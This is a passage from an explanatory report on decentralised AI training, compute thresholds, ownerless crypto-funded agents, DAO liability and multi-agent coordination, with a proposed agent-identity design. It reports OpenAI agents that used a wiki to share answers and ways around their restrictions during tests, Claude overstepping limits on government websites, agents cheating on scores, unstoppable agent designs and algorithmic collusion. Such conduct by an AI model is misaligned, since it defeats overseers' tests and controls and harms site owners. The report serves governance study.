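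Epoch AI compared decentralised training with other large networks to judge how long the growth could last. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years.

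The last figure looks too high. At 20-fold a year, runs would become 50 times larger in about 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. Closing the gap with the frontier would take about five years at that rate, and decentralised runs would by then be more than three million times larger. New chips will raise the limit somewhat, but Epoch AI's doubts about catching up this decade still look well founded.

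Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is an especially close comparison. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate simulations, while machines training one model have to keep combining their results. Bitcoin shows that people will buy a lot of equipment when a network pays them, but a project that pays in cryptocurrency can lose participants when the price falls. According to BlockEden.xyz, Bittensor's currency lost at least a fifth of its value when the Covenant team left.

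Adding participants also increases how much each one must download, because in Covenant-72B every participant downloads every selected update. With 10,000 participants instead of 20, each would have to download about 20 terabytes per round, which would take 11 hours even at 500 megabytes a second. The network would need to combine updates in stages, or admit only participants with far more equipment, which would increasingly be data centres.

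Epoch AI's optimism about the technology has held up better. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's method to train a model eight times larger, and Covenant-72B is about seven times larger than INTELLECT-1. But a larger model needs more text to make good use of its size, and Covenant-72B was trained on only about as much as INTELLECT-1. It therefore used about eight times as much computing, while Epoch AI's calculation allowed for 64 times as much.

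A decentralised project could still train a powerful model without reaching the frontier. A training run on the scale of Folding@home would use about 40 times as much computing as Covenant-72B did, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. Better training methods would make the resulting model more capable than those two were. If the project published the weights, as Covenant-72B's developers did, anyone could download the model. Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres might not reach models trained this way.

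## Who answers for AI that nobody owns or hosts alone?

Rules for advanced AI usually assume that a known company needs a large data centre to train a model and can withdraw it afterwards. When a company controls its model, a government can act quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the reasons but disabled both models for all customers because, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, it could not check users' nationality in real time. Mitchell reported on 2 July that Anthropic had restored access after the government lifted the controls.

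No government could do the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or to an agent that paid its own server bills.

### Why laws count computation

To regulate dangerous models, governments need a way to identify them, preferably before they are trained. Several have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

| Law | Threshold | Compared with Covenant-72B's training | Main duties | Status |
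|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 208 times as much | Report the training run and safety practices | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 times as much | Evaluate the model's safety, including by simulated attacks | Adopted in June 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 208 times as much | Publish safety information and report incidents | Enacted in 2025 |

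*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains why thresholds are based on training computation. Models generally become more capable with more computation, and developers cannot train without it. The amount used is an objective number that developers can estimate before training and others can verify later. Because a very large run costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

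A model the size of Covenant-72B, for example, would need to be trained on about 23 trillion tokens of text to reach the EU threshold. A developer can work this out before buying any chips, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

Computation is still only a rough guide to danger. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and updating it as training methods improve. Models above the threshold would be tested, and the results would determine how strictly to treat them.

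Critics doubt that updates to compute thresholds can keep up with the technology. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter article from autumn 2024, points out that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller companies. But if legislators raise the threshold, they may miss small models that developers have learned to train efficiently. Eighteen months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original version on some important tests. Newer models can also improve their answers by reasoning for longer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

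California's legislature tried to solve the first problem in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The final version would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so developers could have used more computing over time without being covered. This would have protected small companies but made the law more likely to miss a small, efficient model.

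### When the training run spreads out

A threshold is useful only if someone can see how much computation a developer has used. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Banks face a similar problem when customers split deposits to avoid reporting rules. Cloud companies could detect some of this by sharing information, but in mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identity checks for cloud customers was too slow.

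Decentralised training could also spread powerful models more widely. Many people rely on a few large companies to publish weights, and those companies could stop. Volunteers might then pool their machines to train replacements or, more easily, to improve models that are already public.

A training run also becomes harder to stop when the machines coordinate directly with one another. If one fails, the others can reorganise and accept a replacement. This protects the run against broken equipment, but it would work equally well against a regulator who seized a few of the machines. No training network had fully reached this stage when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

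They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They suggest asking how much it adds to the risk from what people can already do with existing models. If decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and defences improve in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, think fears about decentralised training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing from them, and connecting many secret data centres would require easily spotted construction work.

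This is convincing for the most advanced models, which need more computing power every year. It is less reassuring about the legal thresholds, which stay fixed until they are changed. A decentralised run on the scale of Folding@home would use about twice the EU threshold and still produce a model far behind the frontier. Transformer also cautions that companies that rely more on reinforcement learning could do without some of the large facilities that make training easy to monitor.

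*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study (Rahman, 2026), concludes that distributed training could let a determined developer evade rules based on computing power unless governments add other ways to detect it.

### Looking beyond the data centre

One option is a chip registry, which would record who owns each advanced processor and where it is, including after a resale. Covenant-72B needed advanced processors, so a registry could have helped a regulator find many of its participants. But the registry would not show what the chips were computing, and it could hardly cover every home graphics card. It would also contain sensitive information about businesses that had done nothing wrong.

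Employees may notice a hidden training run before a regulator does. A company would need engineers to run it and accountants to pay for the equipment, and any of them might report it if the law protected them from dismissal. Whistleblowers would probably matter less in an open project such as Covenant-72B, which recruited strangers and published its results, so a regulator could have joined the network and watched. It is harder to find someone who can stop such a project.

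Governments can also place duties on whoever deploys a model. Regulators know who runs a licensed water utility and where it operates, whether its AI came from a large company or a network of volunteers. They could require the utility to record which model schedules its pumps, test each new version and maintain a fallback. These duties would work even if nobody knew who had trained the model. They offer little protection against attackers, who operate outside the licensing system.

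### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete other people's copies or stop them from changing those copies. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, cite research in which a few hours of further training completely removed an open-weight model's safeguards. A developer should therefore test how a model behaves without its safeguards before publishing the weights.

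Kryś and colleagues see specialised hardware as a remaining point of control, but it matters less for small models. Covenant-72B is far too large for a home graphics card, while Teutonic-I takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a good one. A government that monitors data centres might notice someone running thousands of copies of a large model but would not notice one person using a small model at home. This gap will matter more as small models improve.

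### Agents with their own money

Some developers want to build agents that no person can control after launch. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks, most of them from a 2025 conference. The basic design works like this:

1. The developer puts the agent's program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter.
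2. The sealed area also holds the secret key to the agent's cryptocurrency wallet, so only the agent can spend the money.
3. The processor produces a cryptographic proof that the program inside is the one the developer published.
4. The agent pays the owners of the machines it runs on, and can continue for as long as it has money.

An early example was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey launched in 2024 with its own social media account. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Fans then created a cryptocurrency around the chatbot, which briefly reached a total value of $1 billion. Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with human trustees to guide it.

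The interviewees mostly wanted such agents because they distrusted people. If only the agent holds the key, its founder cannot steal the investors' money, but may also be unable to correct a mistake. In an experiment called Spore.fun, attackers filled an agent's social media feed with false messages until it wrongly identified a cryptocurrency as its own. One developer said it was technically very difficult to prove that an agent had shut down for good and would not start again elsewhere.

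Spore.fun included an automatic off-switch. If the market value of an agent's currency fell for two weeks, the server stopped running the agent. This would stop agents that investors had abandoned, but not a harmful agent that made money.

Hu and colleagues write that no higher power can shut down an agent built this way. Their interviews suggest few agents are that independent. One interviewee pointed out that the AI models do not run on the blockchain and that the agents act through centralised platforms. Another said most agents collapse when they lose their data feeds or access to outside software. A company that supplies a model over the internet can usually stop an agent by closing the account it uses. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented machines would be harder to stop, because the owner of each machine would have to refuse to host it.

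The number of working agents also seems much smaller than the number of registered ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined registrations up to May 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum had a valid file and at least one working connection, compared with 4% and 15% on the other two blockchains studied.

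Since ordinary law may not reach these agents, Hu and colleagues want safeguards built into the networks that agents use. One idea is to give each agent a reputation score, with fewer privileges for agents that behave badly. This will not restrain a harmful agent if its owner can easily fake good reviews. ERC-8004 has a system for collecting reviews, but Xiong and colleagues found that between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts.

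### How courts find someone responsible

Courts have already dealt with organisations that claim to have no owner. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), holders of a particular cryptocurrency token vote on decisions, and programs on a blockchain carry out much of the work. If a DAO has not registered as a company, it may be unclear whom an injured person can sue.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. In June 2023 the CFTC (2023) announced that a federal judge had ruled the DAO a "person" that could break the law and ordered it to pay $643,542. The judge also ordered any company that hosted the DAO's website or registered its web address to take the site down. In a separate order, the CFTC had held the founders liable as members of the DAO.

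Nobody defended Ooki DAO in court, so the ruling is a weaker precedent. According to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, anyone who appeared might have identified themselves as a member and become personally liable. The order to the web companies may be a more useful model for AI. A regulator that cannot find an agent's owner can still approach the businesses that keep it online, although programs on a blockchain could keep running without a website.

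Private lawsuits have relied on partnership law. In most US states, people who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without signing anything, and each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. If a thousand partners caused a $10 million loss, the victims could try to recover all of it from the richest one. According to the law firm Proskauer, a court ruled in March 2023 that token holders of bZx DAO could be partners, and so potentially liable for negligence after a phishing attack in which users lost cryptocurrency.

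Lido DAO runs a service that earns rewards for people who deposit cryptocurrency. Andrew Samuels, an investor, sued after losing money on its tokens. The defence was that Lido DAO was only software. In November 2024 a federal court in California rejected this, finding that the alleged conduct was that of "an entity run by people", of whom there were about 70. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that some large investors could be liable as partners because they had allegedly "meaningfully participated" in running the organisation.

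It remains unclear how much participation makes someone a partner. Every Lido token carries a vote, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. If voting rights were enough, someone who bought one token could become liable for debts incurred before they joined. The court was also deciding only whether the case could go ahead. In September 2025 it ruled that the defendants had waited too long to demand private arbitration, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025).

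These cases suggest that courts will look for people who founded an organisation, profited from it or kept it running. Some agent developers expect this. One, who had not launched the currency associated with an agent, still told Hu and colleagues in an interview, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". A court would have more trouble with an agent whose developer had really given up control. If that agent damaged a water supply, the court might identify somebody to pay, but the agent could still be running.

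### Who was in charge of Bittensor?

Networks that describe themselves as decentralised may still depend on a few people. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, accused Bittensor of this when it left the network on 9 April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". Three people jointly approve upgrades to the network, but Dare alleged that one of its co-founders, Jacob Steeves, effectively controls the group and makes changes whenever he wants.

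Dare said Steeves had suspended the network's payments to Covenant's projects, taken away Covenant's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawn its technical infrastructure and sold large amounts of tokens to put pressure on the company. According to Unchained, suspending the payments would have cut off the team's income.

Steeves replied the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports. He said he had no power to suspend payments, and that he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's projects because they were not running. The sales, he said, affected payments in the same way as anyone else's trades would, and amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what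 the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

Both sides had money at stake. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that Covenant sold 37,000 of the network's tokens, worth about $10.2 million, as it left. The published statements don't show who was right about the payments. But even by Steeves's account, investors can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, so someone who holds many of them can have considerable power without special privileges.

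Regulators have some reason for optimism, because a court could order the three people who approve upgrades to change the network's software. Participants might refuse the change and keep running a copy of the old version, but they would have to organise this themselves. The dispute also shows why it is worth asking who can change the software, stop the payments or exclude a participant, however a network is described. The people with those powers may be able to stop a harmful training run, and courts are likely to take an interest in them if they do not.

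### What decentralisation offers

Decentralised AI could reduce the power of a few companies. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues that these companies hold so much of the computing power, money and expertise that governments may depend on them for the evidence needed to regulate them. He wants many institutions to be able to test and challenge advanced models. Published weights would help, since outsiders can download and examine a model without asking its developer for access.

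Pooled computing could also help smaller organisations compete. Hyperdimensional notes that most universities have at best a few hundred processors for all their researchers. Several universities could combine their processors for a project too large for any one of them, and start-ups could borrow spare capacity from data centres.

Decentralised training perhaps has its clearest advantage in privacy. Kryś and colleagues point out that far more data exists in private hands than on the public internet, including conversations and recordings from cars. Owners who won't hand over their data might let a model train on it locally and send back only the changes to the parameters. Data could also stay within its own country, which would make international projects easier. Those parameter changes can still reveal something about the data, so a hospital or water utility would need further protection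 before taking part.

A local copy of a model also protects infrastructure operators if the supplier withdraws its service. A utility that relied on Fable 5 in June would have lost access to it without warning.

Most of these benefits do not require a system that nobody can stop. Ten universities can pool their processors and still appoint someone who can halt the run. A utility can keep its data and model on site, and its operators can still switch the model off. The case for removing all off-switches is strongest where people have good reason to fear whoever would control them, such as a dishonest founder or a repressive government. That fear is a serious concern for systems that hold people's savings or private messages, but a town's water supply needs an operator who can intervene.

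## What happens when agents of many owners meet online?

A water utility can know who owns its scheduling agent but very little about the other agents it deals with. An electricity supplier's agent may offer the scheduling agent cheap night-time power, a contractor's agent may send it a repair report, and a stranger's agent may edit a public page about river levels that it reads every morning. Nobody oversees all of these agents. In 2026 thousands of agents helped one another on public websites, apparently without being instructed to. The best-documented group belonged to a single company, so it shows how readily agents can coordinate but is weaker evidence about agents with different owners.

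### How agents influence one another

Agents can send each other messages. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes how quickly companies have agreed on standards for this. Google released one called Agent2Agent in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, and another, x402, lets agents pay each other small sums. A message can carry an offer, a request, a false claim or the hidden instructions described earlier as prompt injection.

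Agents can also affect each other through markets without communicating. If one agent buys a large amount of power for 2 a.m., the price at that hour rises, and other agents may move their pumping to 3 a.m.

Agents can leave information for one another in shared files or on public websites. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used one of the company's file-sharing services as a message board. An agent that edits a web page may change what another agent does weeks later, even if neither has any record of the other. Biologists call this indirect coordination stigmergy, as when ants follow a scent trail that other ants have left. An owner who checks only the messages an agent sends and receives would miss this coordination.

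### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort multi-agent failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, usually in secret and to someone else's disadvantage.

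Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on US rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and used versions of GPT-3.5, which are now old, but two utilities could easily create a similar conflict by accident. If a pipe bursts between their networks, one agent might follow a rule to raise the pressure for its customers while the other closes valves to stop the leak.

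Conflict can arise even when every agent serves its owner well. Suppose ten utilities draw water from the same underground source. Pumping an extra million litres earns a utility $1,000 but costs the group $3,000 in lost future supply, or $300 each. Pumping more therefore gains the utility $700, so an agent that counts only its own utility's money will do it. If all ten agents do the same, each utility earns $1,000 and loses $3,000. Better forecasting would not solve this. The utilities need a shared limit, or a charge that makes each one pay for the loss it causes the others.

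Language models have done poorly in tests of managing a shared resource. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but agents that see the danger still have a reason to take more if they expect others to do so.

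The evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which widely adopted pricing software from 2017. The original study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2020), found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28% after both had adopted the software but did not change when only one had. This suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing, although the researchers inferred adoption from changes in pricing patterns and could not inspect the software.

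Programs can learn this without communicating because each can respond quickly to the other. Suppose two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. A station that cuts its price earns €1,500 a day until its rival responds, after which both earn €600. If the rival takes a week to respond, the price cut earns an extra €3,500, and it takes almost nine days of the price war to lose that much. If the rival responds within an hour, the cut earns only about €20 extra, which is lost in little more than an hour. A program that learns by trial and error could discover that cutting prices doesn't pay. Agents that sell battery power to a grid operator could learn the same thing, and each owner could truthfully deny having agreed to anything.

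Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. The warning seems right for collusion, since an agent that models its rivals well should find profitable arrangements sooner. The effect on conflict is less certain, because capable agents could also negotiate and enforce agreements that people find too slow or expensive to arrange.

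### Thousands of posts on a quiet wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, into a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed around 18,000 posts. Their published data list 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026). The researchers believe the agents were taking timed tests in which they had to look up information online, and that OpenAI had meant them to read websites but not write to them.

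Agents sometimes received the same questions. Once one had posted an answer on the wiki, others could copy it and respond almost at once, so agents that checked the wiki had an advantage in the test. Agents also shared ways around their restrictions, and one reported using such a method 14 minutes after another had posted it. Around 13,000 of the edits came in the week after 16 June, an average of more than one a minute.

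The first person to respond was the site's volunteer moderator, who began deleting the pages in June. Agents then created backup pages, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had found the agents and shut them down. Outsiders discovered the posts only in late August, by searching the web for unauthorised agents. The public learned of the posts on 4 September, almost four months after they began. OpenAI has since confirmed its role and promised a framework for reporting such incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It is up to governments to decide whether such reports should be compulsory.

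The known harm was small. The agents filled a little-used website with their own notes and left a volunteer to clean up. They also spoiled OpenAI's test, because an agent's score no longer measured what it could do alone. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes traces the agents left on other sites, including about 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics. Agents also requested one page on a university's website tens of thousands of times, and left a user's access key in a public log.

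Volunteers linked likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but much of it lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually could not tell who was running them.

The wiki incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without a plan from their developer, but weaker evidence about decentralised AI, because OpenAI ran all the agents and could stop them. The agents were also probably very similar. Agents built on the same model may search in the same places and easily understand each other's notes, and these agents had the same kind of test to pass. A battery company's agent and a water utility's agent would have less in common and less reason to help each other. Nobody has documented a comparable case among agents with thousands of different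 owners.

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, writes in Import AI (2026) that as agents become more capable, they will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems, which could help them develop their own goals. He also describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that began to cheat while solving mathematical problems. The agents were tested with a score to maximise, which gave them an obvious reason to share answers. An agent that a utility rewards for low electricity bills might have a similar reason to exchange information with agents at other utilities, and its owner might not object until the result looked like collusion.

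### Claude on government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and reached data it was not supposed to have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

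Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It informed the White House and each agency involved, and withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A form submitted by mistake could do more harm at a utility. For example, if an agent reported a gas leak that did not exist, the utility would have to send a crew.

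One developer again ran all the agents, and Anthropic describes a problem with what Claude did to websites, not with coordination among agents. In an earlier review of cybersecurity tests that had gone wrong, Anthropic found that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases therefore support different precautions. A developer can check each agent's actions to catch a form it should not have sent, but has to compare many agents' activity to notice that they are sharing answers.

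### What Moltbook shows about agents with different owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes closer to a place where agents of many owners meet. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers or rented servers. No company assigns the agents their tasks. Moltbook had more than 770,000 registered agents by March 2026, according to Ruan, but only about 12% were active during the period researchers studied. The researchers found signs that some agents were specialising in roles and developing shared norms. When agents tried to solve a task together, they succeeded 6.7% of the time.

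It is hard to know how much of this the agents did by themselves. People choose an agent's instructions and can tell it what to post, and they can also pretend to be agents. Wiz, the security company that found a serious leak in Moltbook's database in early 2026, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. It also found no check on whether an account belonged to an AI.

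In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to separate human influence from machine behaviour. OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post regularly, and human intervention disrupts the pattern. Li examined six episodes that attracted wide attention, such as agents apparently founding a religion, and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent. The method is imperfect, since a person can post on a schedule and an agent can respond irregularly to events, but the findings give good reason to doubt the most dramatic stories about Moltbook.

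The security failures are better established. Ruan reports that the leak exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which could let anyone who found them post as someone else's agent. Attackers also published 1,184 malicious "skills", add-on packages that give an OpenClaw agent new abilities. Researchers found more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet in 82 countries. If a contractor installed one of those skills and then used the same agent to write reports for a water utility, the utility could be at risk too. At present, careless owners and attackers on open networks seem a more immediate danger than agents that organise themselves.

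### Identifying agents, limiting them and undoing mistakes

Most safety research tries to improve the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose building shared systems around agents as well. They compare this to road safety, where training drivers is useful but towns also need traffic lights and speed limits. The proposed infrastructure has three functions:

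| Function | Main tools | Possible use at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions | Identity binding, certificates, agent IDs | Find out which company answers for an agent |
| Shaping interactions | Agent channels, oversight layers, communication standards, commitment devices | Keep agents away from systems for human customers and hold unusual requests for review |
| Detecting and undoing harm | Incident reports, rollbacks | Suspend an agent and cancel its mistaken order |

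Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its registered keeper. The link can stay private, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when the law requires. A certificate is a claim about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An agent ID is a unique number for one running copy of an agent, together with its certificates. If that agent creates others to do parts of a job, their IDs can point back to it, which would help expose a harmful plan split into harmless-looking steps.

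An agent channel gives agents their own entrance to a website or service. If a harmful message starts to spread from agent to agent, the operator can close that entrance and leave the one for people open. An oversight layer monitors for actions that need attention and lets a person or another system step in. Commitment devices hold agents to their agreements, for instance by releasing a payment only after delivery.

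These tools differ in how many organisations must adopt them before they become useful. An agent ID has little value if nobody else recognises it, but a utility can immediately add an oversight layer or a way to reverse orders, even if no other company does. It should probably start with those, since common identity standards may take years.

Public records alone are often not enough to investigate an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reports based on them leave out useful evidence such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. The developer or owner usually holds that evidence, so investigators need a way to get it without publishing everything the agent has read.

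The US standards institute NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards and open protocols, and to support research on the security and identity of agents. NIST has also asked how existing methods for identifying software and granting it access could work for agents. This is a sensible start, because utilities already use some of those methods. However, NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and a common format for agent IDs would not by itself require anyone to use one.

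### One request, from owner to utility

Suppose a cold-storage company wants to earn money by using less electricity on Thursday evening, when the local utility expects high demand. If the tools described above were in place, its request could work like this:

1. **The owner gets an identity for the agent.** The company proves who it is to a registry, which issues an agent ID linked to the company.
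2. **The owner limits the agent's authority.** The company signs a delegation record, which states that the agent may offer a cut of up to 2 MW between 6 p.m. and 8 p.m. on Thursday, for at least $300 per megawatt-hour. The record expires at midnight.
3. **The agent delegates part of the job.** It asks a second agent to control the freezers. The second agent's record points back to the first and cannot grant any power that the first does not have.
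4. **The agent contacts the utility.** It uses the utility's agent channel and presents its ID, its delegation record and an offer. The utility's system checks the signatures and expiry time, and asks the registry whether anyone has cancelled the ID.
5. **The utility decides.** Fixed rules accept offers of up to 1 MW automatically. This one is larger, so the oversight layer sends it to an operator, who accepts it.
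6. **The freezers reduce their demand.** The utility's own meter confirms the cut, and the utility pays the company $1,200 for 4 megawatt-hours.
7. **Both sides keep the records.** If something goes wrong, they can see who authorised each step.

Now suppose the second agent switches off a freezer that holds a hospital's vaccines. The delegation record should have excluded that freezer, and an alarm on it would be a useful extra precaution. The company can cancel the agents' authority, switch the freezer back on and return part of the payment, but it can't restore vaccines that have already become too warm. Rollbacks therefore work best for orders, payments and settings, while actions that could cause physical damage need limits that prevent them.

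The records would show that the hospital's problem began with the cold-storage company rather than the utility, but not whether the agent made a good decision or the company had described the freezers correctly. The utility would also have to add up the offers it accepted, because together they could strain the grid, as with the correlated controllers described earlier.

### What the law would still have to add

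A valid signature does not settle who must pay for a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "legal attribution gap". Current standards can show that an agent exists and that a computer system gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave it authority had the right to do so. In the cold-storage example, an employee might have signed the delegation record without permission to sell the company's flexibility.

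Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each agent to at least one legal person. A machine-readable contract would state what the agent may do, and software would check each action against the contract and current law before allowing it. If the registry or owner withdrew the agent's authority, the agent could no longer act through any system that required registration.

This could make simple limits much easier to enforce. A computer can reliably check whether an offer exceeds 2 MW or arrives after midnight, but it will have more trouble deciding whether an agent has acted "reasonably", because even courts sometimes take years to interpret that word. Blycha and colleagues say they still need to formally describe possible attacks and test their proposal in practice, so it is an early, unproven design.

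Ruan asks which institutions a society of agents would need. The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that a lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides these four tasks into 64 smaller functions and finds evidence that the OpenClaw network covers at most 19% of them. The network has markets and technical tools but almost no courts, enforcement or agreed values.

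The percentage depends on Ruan's choice of functions and on yes-or-no judgements from public documents. Ruan also acknowledges that deceptive agents would try to get around institutions. Still, the comparison shows a real gap. If a contractor's agent and a utility's agent disagree about a delivery, they can use a payment standard to transfer the money but not to decide who deserves it.

### Agents that never register, and who controls the registry

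Identity systems work best on people who are willing to follow the rules. An attacker can run an open-weight model without registering it, and an agent without an owner may have nobody to register it. A utility can refuse unregistered agents access to its pumps and its power purchases, but it can less easily keep them away from its website, email address or public fault-report form, where it may mistake them for people. Chan and colleagues note that the picture puzzles websites use to detect bots are unreliable.

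Agent IDs might have helped DseWiki's moderator by showing at once whom to contact. But a nearly abandoned wiki was unlikely to require them, so OpenAI would have had to attach an ID to everything its agents sent, including edits it did not expect them to make. Developers could add the ID where an agent's traffic leaves their systems, so that the agent cannot remove it.

Registration can also fail when certificates are unreliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from the label. A utility that relied on such a certificate could be worse off than one that treated every outside agent with suspicion.

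Requiring agents to identify their owners also reduces privacy. A record of every request that a household's agent makes could reveal when the family is at home and which medical equipment it uses. The loss of anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. Utilities could reduce these risks by collecting identities only for actions with serious consequences, and not, for example, when an agent looks up tomorrow's water restrictions. They could also keep the logs for a limited time and leave the owner's name with an intermediary.

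Whoever issues identities would gain considerable power. An issuer could refuse a competitor's agents, charge high fees or cancel a critic's ID. A government that in June ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign customers could also order a registry to block those customers' agents. Using several issuers would reduce this power, but attackers would look for the one with the weakest checks.

Utilities also need to prepare for outages at the ID issuer. If each ID lasts an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for an hour at most, but an outage of more than an hour could shut out every honest agent. IDs that last a month would keep working through the outage, but they would also give a thief much longer. A utility could use short-lived IDs for agents that change equipment and longer ones for those that only read data. It should also let customers make urgent requests by telephone, so that a household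 doesn't lose its water because its agent has no valid ID.

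## What do laws and official guidance require now?

Most of the protections described so far, from fallbacks to agent IDs, are voluntary for utilities. As of December 2026, the binding rules mostly concern cybersecurity, grid reliability and emergency planning, and they apply to an AI controller much as they do to any other software. The EU has passed rules for AI in critical infrastructure, but these do not apply until December 2027 and may leave out many controllers.

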